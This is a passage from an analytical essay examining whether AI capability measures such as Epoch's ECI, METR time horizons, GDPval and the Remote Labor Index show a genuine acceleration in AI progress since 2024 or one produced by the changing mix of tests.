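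The researchers also ran a more targeted check on whether companies train for particular tests or publish selectively. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had ever reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine of them optimized-for and ten not. They estimated models' capabilities separately from each group, putting the same anchor test in both to make the two scales comparable, and repeated this with different anchors.

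Capabilities averaged 0.12 units higher on the tests that developers report, or between two and three months of progress. The researchers compared this gap with the gaps from random splits of the tests. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so the difference could easily be chance. But with only 19 tests, a modest effect would be hard to detect. Based on the average p-value of 0.22, the gap would probably have needed to be one and a half to two times as large to be statistically significant.

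This result is some evidence that developers' models don't do dramatically better on the tests developers advertise. However, it compares levels of capability, so it doesn't show whether the advantage has grown over time. It also can't detect anything that affects advertised and unreported tests equally. Builders of the unreported tests had the same reasons to aim just beyond current models, and companies may train for general kinds of task that appear in both groups.

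### Would the index notice a speed-up?

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect faster progress. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then at least twice as fast. Each model took a random quarter of the simulated tests, and the researchers kept only scores between roughly 5% and 95%. They fitted the index to those scores and drew a line with one bend through the capabilities of the best models, letting the data determine where the bend fell. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line's slope after the bend was large enough relative to its slope before.

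With moderate noise, detecting a doubling in speed took two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also falsely reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations of steady progress, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 10% chance that progress really has doubled in speed, and the method always detects a doubling, a reported acceleration would be correct only about 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23% of the time. The researchers recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate further. When they ran the method on real results, it found that progress had nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, but Lewis thinks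 a change in the tests could explain this result.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated test builders don't react to faster progress. Test difficulty rises at the same pace as capability until 2027, then stays at that pace when capability progress doubles. In the example settings, new tests start half a unit above the typical new model. With a slope of 4 and initial progress of 0.55 units a year, the typical new model scores about 12% on a new test before the speed-up, about 55% one year after it, and about 92% after two years.

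Real test builders would probably notice a speed-up within months and make harder tests. The fit could still work, since it estimates each test's difficulty and slope, but more of the new scores would be near zero. Builders might also widen their tests, which would then measure any one level of capability less precisely. The simulation leaves out the response by builders that is most likely to hide a speed-up, so detection in practice could take longer than two to three months. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, whereas the simulation has a single sharp bend.

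### Do all tests have the same curve?

Lewis accepts that the mathematics can separate improvements in models from changes in tests, but argues that it relies on the doubtful assumption that every test's S-curve has the same basic shape. The fit can only shift and stretch the curve for each test, so on every test, going from 50% to 73% must take exactly as much improvement as going from 73% to 88%.

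Real tests may not behave this way. One might contain many easy tasks and a few extremely hard ones, so scores rise quickly and then stall. Another might have errors in its answer key that stop even a perfect model from scoring above 92%.

Suppose the older test in the four-model example has such a ceiling. C's score of 88% would then mean it solves about 96% of the valid questions. The first row of this table uses the usual curve, and the second includes the ceiling.

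| Assumption about the older test | A to B | B to C | C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score is 100% | 0.50 units | 0.25 units | 0.25 units |
| Maximum score is 92% | 0.56 units | 0.44 units | 0.44 units |

D never took the older test, but its estimated improvement over C still rises by three quarters. The ceiling changes the estimated gain from B to C, which the fit uses to estimate the slope of the newer test. An error in the shape of one test's curve can therefore distort estimates from other tests in the chain, and here it makes progress appear to slow much more than it did.

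Lewis argues that if researchers dropped the assumption and let each test have any rising curve, they could still rank models but could no longer measure the distances between them. Without those distances, they could not tell whether progress is speeding up.

Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about equally well. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%, so the quality of the predictions evidently doesn't depend on the exact curve.

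That only partly answers Lewis. The two shapes imply different distances near 0% and 100%. On the straight line, going from 90% to 95% takes the same improvement as going from 50% to 55%, while on the S-curve it takes 3.7 times as much. If both fit equally well, we can't tell from the data which distances are right. The researchers also changed the shape for all tests at once, whereas Lewis's concern is that different tests have different shapes.

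Lewis expects that another curve would change the gaps between particular models but change the overall picture little. When he replaced ECI values with ranks, which discard the distances between models, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values. Claims about the broad rise in capability therefore don't depend much on the curve.

The same result is weak evidence that the distances between scores are right. Ranks depend on how often companies release models. If a company released ten small upgrades instead of one big one, the rank of its best model would rise by ten places instead of one, even though the final model was the same. A correlation of 0.97 is also too low to settle whether progress has accelerated. For evenly spaced dates, a line whose slope doubles halfway along has a correlation of about 0.99 with a straight line, so two measures can agree almost completely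 even when only one shows progress doubling in speed.

### When the set of tests changes

Even with the right curves, an index can track progress over many years only if it keeps measuring the same thing. The set of tests that can still distinguish models keeps changing, a problem Krakauer calls a "moving battery". He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and looked for the single weighted combination that captured the most variation between models. For the 19 models with results on five main benchmarks, that combination captured 90% of the variation.

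Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. That is still high, so a single number is a reasonable summary of these tests. He also found that, on four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

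Krakauer then added the science benchmark GPQA Diamond to the four benchmarks to see whether a harder test changed what the combination measured. With the original four, the weights hardly changed as he added newer models. With GPQA Diamond included, adding the model DeepSeek V3 rotated the weights by 6.4 degrees. That is more than ten times the largest rotation without GPQA Diamond, but still small, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 between the old and new weights.

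He also reports that the effective number of separate abilities rose from 1.3 to 1.9 once the set included GPQA Diamond. This figure is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives 1.23 for the full set of models. His results suggest that new tests can change what an index measures, but they don't show a large change so far.

Zhu found a bigger effect on the distances between models. If a test works the same way in every period, models with the same overall capability should get similar scores on it whatever year they came out. Zhu could check this for nine of the linking benchmarks, and six failed. They may have failed because models had seen the questions in training, but other differences between models from different years could also explain it.

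Zhu refitted the capability scale without those six benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated fall in the price of AI at a given level of capability, from January 2025 to July 2026, became much smaller. Zhu calculated it with three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten linking tests | Yearly price fall, without the six |
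|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the range of plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Estimates shrunk towards the average of similar-aged models | 53% | 30% |
| No correction | 59% | 32% |

The prices were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the capability scale. Under the treatment Zhu chose in advance, the difference could be due to chance, but under the other two it was statistically significant. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about how far apart models are. This supports Lewis's argument with real data.

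The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks, so Zhu's result doesn't show that AI progress was much slower than the full index indicates. Removing the benchmarks changed the estimated relationship between capability and price, which depends on the gaps between cheap and expensive models. Those gaps are sensitive to which benchmarks the index includes.

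The findings on precision are more encouraging, because the most capable models have the most certain scores. The typical standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, mainly because people test leading models on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the opposite, since the best models are close to the maximum on many tests.

Combining tests helps with random error, and saturation of individual tests needn't make the whole index imprecise for the most capable models. But the most capable fifth contains more than 150 models, so the average for that group may not apply to the single best one. A standard error is also reliable only if the statistical model is right, and it doesn't include any bias that the tests share. Zhu's scale and the ECI agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but they use much of the same data,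 so they would share many of the same errors.

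## Is the speed-up measured since 2024 real or a product of the tests?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons both began rising faster at some point in 2024. That year, AI companies began releasing reasoning models, and test builders brought out many new maths, coding and reasoning tests. Either change could have caused the faster rise, so 2024 is a good case for finding out whether the choice of tests can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't.

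### The size of the bend

Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of about 1.95. Adding results from before 2023 reduced the factor to about 1.7. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress on the ECI at roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. That analysis goes back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch also found a speed-up in METR's time horizons, but it was smaller (40% instead of 90%) and came six months later, in October 2024.

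METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the original set of tasks and for a revised set, which adds 73 tasks and drops 15:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On either set of tasks, progress since 2024 looks about twice as fast as the average since 2019. But replacing some of the tasks shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth, though nobody was trying to change the trend. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

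Errors in the newest time horizons are too small to explain the speed-up. METR puts GPT-4o, from May 2024, at about 5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320. If horizons had doubled every 196 days, Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 36 minutes. For that to be the true figure, METR would have to be overstating the gain about ninefold. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. Combined with the possible 60% reduction for errors in task lengths, that would explain only about a threefold overstatement.

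### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a curve that bends upwards predicts new results better than a straight line. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that scores how accurately a model's programs classify data. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from slowest to fastest growth between a single straight line and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest.

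They fitted each curve to the early results only, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit past results, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly. The broad conclusions held when they dropped individual results, and when they counted only companies' main numbered releases instead of every record-setting model.

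On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on particular measures, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar claim about the time horizon alone.

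WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't recently trained them for. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a speed-up.

Epoch's method is good at distinguishing a real change in a measure's rate of improvement from noise, but it can't show whether the measure itself became distorted. If newer tests exaggerate every gain, a trend line that speeds up will still predict later scores better than a straight one. The three measures that sped up also aren't independent, since FrontierMath feeds both the ECI and the mathematics index. The agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon looks like better evidence, because the ECI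 didn't use METR's tasks when Epoch launched it.

### A scale that tilts towards reasoning

Lewis doubts even that agreement. He points out that the bend in the ECI coincides with a surge of new tests, mostly of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the things reasoning models do best. He also compared the slopes that the ECI's fit gives to different tests, and found that those released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The ratio rises to about two without regularisation, the fit's penalty on extreme values.

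He attributes this to a change in what the scale measures. A single number for capability combines different abilities, and their weights depend on which tests are included. When builders added many reasoning tests, the number came to measure something closer to reasoning, just as companies released models that were unusually good at it. Newer models would then get higher capability estimates and newer tests steeper slopes, even if nothing had sped up overall.

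Lewis also thinks this explains the results of Epoch's study. WeirdML is a single test with a fairly low slope, so no change in slope could produce a bend, and it shows none. In the mathematics index, the only part from before 2024 is the hardest level of MATH, whose slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer parts. The bend in that index looks smaller to him than the one in the ECI, as he would expect from a smaller change in slope, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

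Steeper slopes alone don't prove any of this, because the fit estimates slopes to correct for steep tests. In this invented example, older tests are 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, and newer tests are the reverse. Gains are in points per year.

| Situation | Knowledge | Reasoning | Older tests show | Newer tests show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning always improves faster | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| Both improve equally | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
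| Reasoning then speeds up | 10 | 20 | 12 | 18 |

In the first row, progress doesn't accelerate, but anyone who switched from the older tests to the newer ones would see measured progress roughly double, from 8 to 17. A joint fit can mostly avoid this mistake by treating the newer tests as about twice as steep, which keeps its estimate of progress at 8.

The other two rows are harder to correct. At first, both kinds of test rise at 10 points a year, so nothing in the data leads the fit to treat them differently. When reasoning speeds up, the newer tests rise at 18 points a year, while an even mixture of the two abilities would rise at 15. An index that relies on the newer tests therefore shows a speed-up of 80% when the balanced figure is 50%. The newer tests' tilt toward reasoning exaggerates the acceleration here, but reasoning did speed up.

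Regularisation could cause some of the first kind of error. If the newer tests are twice as steep but the penalty holds the estimate at 1.5, the fit could overstate newer models' gains by a factor of about 2/1.5 = 1.33. Dividing by 1.33 reduces the measured speed-up of 1.95 to about 1.5, and the lower figure of 1.7 to about 1.3. This is a rough guide, since changing the penalty also changes every other estimate, but it suggests that the penalty alone can't explain the whole speed-up.

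Some evidence suggests that old and new tests measure different things. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the single scale into four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks with tools), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Compared with people, models are further ahead on scientific knowledge than on fluid intelligence. The trend on a single scale can therefore change slope if the mix of tests changes. The details are less certain because four of the analysis's ten runs settled on a second solution, which places the human groups slightly differently.

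### The join in METR's tasks

METR's tasks come from three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST has longer software tasks, from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench adds a few machine learning research tasks that take about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues created SWAA because models from before 2023 could do almost none of the longer tasks. The early part of METR's trend therefore depends on SWAA and the recent part on HCAST.

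According to Lewis, the trend steepens roughly where models have finished SWAA and start to make progress on HCAST. He plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completes against its release date, and the line gets steeper at about 25%. This share rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling, so a change in the slope of one appears in the other.

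He expects scores to rise faster on HCAST because long tasks string together many short steps. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must be right, a model that succeeds on 95% of single steps completes the task 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 98% completes it 67% of the time. A gain of 3 points on the short tasks therefore becomes a gain of 31 points on the long ones. Steady improvement would look like acceleration as the tasks used to measure models shifted from the short ones to HCAST.

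Kwa and colleagues also mention a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and those over a minute. *How to game the METR plot* objects that a straight-line relation between success and the logarithm of task length seems to fit well only for the SWAA tasks, and that the pattern is quite different above one minute.

If Lewis is right on both counts, the ECI and the time horizon moved from simpler tests to multi-step reasoning at about the same time. The two bends would then have the same cause, so their agreement would add little evidence that progress sped up.

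METR hasn't tested this explanation directly. Its researchers list giving each task its own slope among the reasonable changes they couldn't include in their March 2026 analysis. They did find that leaving out SWAA changes time horizons by less than 10%, which is much smaller than the ninefold gap between Opus 4.5's measured horizon and the one the old trend implies. But this check is inconclusive, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't be measured without SWAA, and the comparison with the old trend depends on them.

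### Checking the bend on unchanged tests

If progress really sped up, it should also show on a set of tests that didn't change. If new tests or the join caused the bend, it should disappear there. The available results are mixed:

| Evidence | If progress sped up | If the tests caused the bend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchanged test (WeirdML) | Bend | Straight line | Straight line, but with little early data |
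| HCAST tasks alone | Bend | Straight line | Depends on whether the record starts with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
| Tests from before 2024 | Bend | Straight line | Sharp bend on ARC-AGI-1, while others were near their ceilings |

Kwa and colleagues report each model's average success rate on the two main collections:

| Model | Release | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% |
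| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 97% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 100% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 99% | 46% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Not tested | 65% |

Models reached the join between SWAA and HCAST well before 2024. GPT-3.5 had nearly finished SWAA in 2022, and GPT-4 was well into HCAST by March 2023. If the join had caused the bend in the trend, the bend should appear in 2022 or early 2023, but Epoch dates it to October 2024.

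HCAST scores then rose only from 23% for GPT-4 to 30% for GPT-4o over 14 months, before climbing to 65% in the next 11 months. On the log-odds scale, which allows for the flat ends of the S-curve, the second rise was about five times as fast. Kwa and colleagues saw the same pattern in time horizons computed without SWAA, which doubled about every six months for models from 2023 and 2024 together, but about every three months for models from 2024 alone. They had only two models from 2023, though, and didn't trust either trend enough to extrapolate it.

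The speed-up disappears if the record starts one model earlier, with GPT-3.5. Log-odds rose by about 1.7 a year from GPT-3.5's 1% to GPT-4o's 30%, and by about 1.6 a year from GPT-4o to o3. On that reading, the average pace on HCAST was steady. GPT-4 was a big jump, models then stalled for a year, and the fast gains that followed only made up for the stall. This reading is fragile too, because GPT-3.5's score is close to the floor, where one or two lucky successes change the log-odds a lot. The HCAST results show that models improved quickly after May 2024, but they don't clearly show that this was faster than the average pace since 2022.

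Fithian's finding that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI adds another possible distortion, because models should race through that stretch even if they improve at a constant rate. The periods below use METR's estimates and the models' release dates:

| Period | 50% time horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | About 220 |
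| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | About 830 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | About 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | About 110 |

Horizons grew fastest while models were crossing the easy stretch, so part of the 2024 speed-up probably comes from the tasks. Once models were past 30 minutes, growth slowed to one doubling every 110 days, which is still about twice as fast as before GPT-4. If the easy stretch explained the whole speed-up, growth should have returned to the old pace, and I find no reading of this table on which it did. METR's 95% intervals for the last two models are wide, and people have timed only five of its 31 longest tasks. But even if the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were 30% shorter, the doubling time would be about 145 days, still faster than before GPT-4.

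ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, is the clearest case of an older test on which progress sped up. Even if GPT-3 could really solve one puzzle in 10,000, the log-odds of solving a puzzle rose about five times as fast in the seven months from GPT-4o to o3 as in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. New tests can't explain this speed-up, since the test stayed the same. But o3 used a great deal of computation to get its score, and abstract puzzles are the kind of task on which reasoning models should do especially well.

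A broad knowledge test would be a better check on whether the speed-up was general. But scores on MMLU, one such test, had already reached about 90% of their estimated maximum by early 2023, which left too little room for a speed-up to show.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and other coding tests were doubling every two to six months, so the recent pace on METR's own tasks wasn't unusual. Some of those tests, such as MATH and GPQA, came out before 2024, and none of them joins SWAA tasks to HCAST tasks as METR's own suite does. The comparison supports METR's estimate of the recent speed, but it doesn't show how fast those horizons grew earlier.

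### Did reasoning models cause it?

The speed-up has a plausible cause, which strengthens the case that it is real. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Companies were also letting models do more computation before answering and using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

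A jump in scores when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 could have produced the bend in the ECI trend, even though the fitted bend falls five months earlier, in April. The fitted line has a single bend and no breaks, so it can't represent a sudden jump. When o1-mini came out, it scored about 4 points higher than the best non-reasoning model of that month. If reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6, the gap between their trend lines shrinks by 8 points for each year one goes back, so the lines cross about six months earlier, in March 2024.

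Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole speed-up. Among non-reasoning models, the best ECI score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 128.8 for GPT-4o, or about 2 points a year, and then to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. A scale that stretched after 2024 would affect these models too, so this fits Lewis's account better than the view that reasoning models caused all of the speed-up. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't a reasoning model either, and its two versions raised the best HCAST score from 30% to 46% within five months of GPT-4o. HCAST used the same tasks throughout, so something besides the ECI's scale must have changed.

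The size of the change in pace among non-reasoning models is very uncertain, because the estimate for the earlier, slower period depends on GPT-4's score. Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the earlier pace would have been about 7 points a year instead of 2.

Epoch concedes part of Lewis's point about generality. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Companies have deliberately targeted these subjects. Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A real but uneven speed-up would also make the ECI tilt, as in the last row of the knowledge and reasoning example, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

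On balance, the evidence favours a real speed-up in mathematics, coding and abstract reasoning. The measured doubling probably overstates the speed-up in general AI capability. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon deserves less weight because the two measurements are not independent.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

If the 2024 speed-up came from a new method, it could also end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) models capability as the product of two parts, the base model and the reasoning added to it. It attributes much of the recent growth to reasoning and suggests that those gains might level off in the near future.

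The ECI shows no sign of this so far:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The last score comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024. The rate is about 18 points a year if measured from GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher. A modest further acceleration is possible, but these scores don't establish one.

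METR's series can't help much here, because the best models have reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, even though the frontier has advanced at a steady pace. Part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, which doesn't move the frontier. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best model went from 130.0 in June 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. That is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, close to what METR found before it added the newest internal models. Over the same period, Anthropic went from roughly 3 points behind the best public model to first place.

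## What do measures show that were not chosen for being hard for current models?

Most of the evidence for faster progress since 2024 comes from tests that people built, or kept using, because they distinguished between current models. One check is to look at tasks that people chose for other reasons, for example because a client had paid for the work. If benchmark scores climb so fast because people chose hard questions, scores on these tasks should climb more slowly.

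### Office work chosen by wages

OpenAI chose the occupations in its *GDPval* test by their total wages (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy and took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Other professionals score a model by comparing its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choosing the better one or declaring a tie.

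When OpenAI released GDPval in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Reviewers removed trivial tasks, but OpenAI didn't choose tasks because models failed them, so the rise shouldn't include the false gain that such selection produces.

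Other selection effects remain. OpenAI released the test when the best score was close to 50%, where a given improvement in ability adds the most points. OpenAI also runs the official evaluation and builds some of the models being tested. A smaller problem is that about 5% of the tasks ask for forecasts of periods that have since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. Brand and Burnham think models may find these easier in hindsight, so scores could drift upwards a little without any gain in ability.

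Like other tidy tests, GDPval probably overstates models' ability more than their speed of improvement. Each task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, whereas office workers often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its performance dropped. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues.

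A much larger sample of work points to steady improvement. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers. They found that models mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master a narrow group of tasks. This is what one would expect if the sudden jumps on some benchmarks come partly from tasks that are all about equally hard. The sample includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it can't show how much of all work models can do.

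### Projects that clients had paid for

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) tests AI on real freelance projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources, and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Typical projects include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost the client $633. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

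The researchers didn't choose projects for being hard for models, but some of their practical requirements had a similar effect. Judges had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer, so the set leaves out back-end programming, which has no visible product. Brand and Burnham point out that the set leans towards multimedia work as a result. Models are generally weaker at multimedia than at text and code, so RLI probably understates what share of remote work they can do. Leaving out tutoring, project management and other work with a lot of human contact has the opposite effect.

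At launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The best rate since then is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The scores for Anthropic's models come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the project counts follow from the scores:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Conditions |
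|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | One hour and up to $30 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | More software and a longer time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Anthropic's Cowork product |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Up to 24 hours and $50, with a second AI as critic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Up to 24 hours and $150, with a second AI as critic |

Better models and better conditions both contributed to this rise. The newest models had far more time, more than 30 professional applications, and a critic that sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5's larger budget was meant to offset its higher prices. Nobody has published a score for Sonnet 4.5 under the new conditions, so the two causes are hard to separate. The sample is also small, and by a standard calculation, sampling error alone gives a range of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5.

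The early automation rates were all below 3%, too low to show most of the improvement between models, even though nobody designed the test to be hard for current models. Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare the AI systems' work directly, asking which version was closer to what a client would accept. Newer models generally won these comparisons.

The choice of judge can distort the trend too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the 3.3% automation rate that people gave four earlier models. The judge then put GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people put them at 6.3% and 8.3%. Its scores would have shown the automation rate rising about sixfold from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, instead of two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator instead of a picture of its own crude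 3D model. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file, which AI systems still do poorly.

RLI's results also raise a doubt about time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Models did about as well on RLI's long projects as on its short ones, or slightly better. For example, models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

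A fixed set of past projects will become less representative of the market over time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. If clients give the easiest jobs to AI and hire people for the rest, the automation rate will be higher on old projects than on new ones. Both companies have a commercial interest in how this market is perceived, but the shift is plausible.

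### An open-ended task and unsolved problems

Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run faster. By the company's own figures, they made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task stayed the same, so a switch to new tests, or to tests on which scores climb faster, can't explain the rise. The task also has no top score, so results didn't bunch up near a maximum.

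The speed-up grew 17-fold in 11 months, doubling about every 80 days, but the models didn't necessarily become 17 times as capable, because the gains from successive code changes multiply. If every successful change made the program 1.5 times as fast, a 3-fold speed-up would take about three changes and a 52-fold speed-up about ten, which is less than four times as many. The hardware must also eventually limit the speed-up. And this is one task, which the developer chose, ran and reported itself, in an area that AI companies have strong reasons to train for.

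Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős consists of mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős that people hadn't solved. It is a useful successor to ordinary mathematics tests because there is no answer key to leak, and a model that solves one of the problems has done something new.

Open problems are still selected because mathematicians haven't solved them, much as adversarial benchmarks are built from questions that a reference model gets wrong. A problem may be unsolved because it is very hard or because few people have tried it. Suppose 20 out of 100 open problems are within reach of any good specialist who spends a month on them. A model at that level could solve all 20, which would look superhuman but would be little evidence of its chances on the other 80. Models also affect the list indirectly, because a problem is no longer open once a model solves it. Early successes on such a set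 are therefore better evidence that models can do useful mathematics than of how fast they are improving.

### Are scores on paid work rising more slowly?

The log-odds of success allow a rough comparison of how fast models improved on tests with very different scores. The table uses each test's score at launch and a later top score.

| Test | Were tasks chosen for model failures? | Scores | Period | Rise in log-odds per year |
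|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | No | 47.6% to 74% | October 2025 to February 2026 | 3.4 |
| RLI | No | 2.5% to 15.8% | October 2025 to June 2026 | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | 8% to 44.4% | January 2025 to February 2026 | 2.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | 5% to 90.4% | March 2025 to July 2026 | 3.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Partly | 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5.7 |

Scores on the two tests of paid work rose faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders used the strictest filter, but more slowly than on the other two filtered tests. The periods compared overlap but don't match exactly. Over the four months covered by the GDPval scores, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at its usual rate of about 15 points a year, so GDPval's gains weren't simply the result of unusually fast progress overall.

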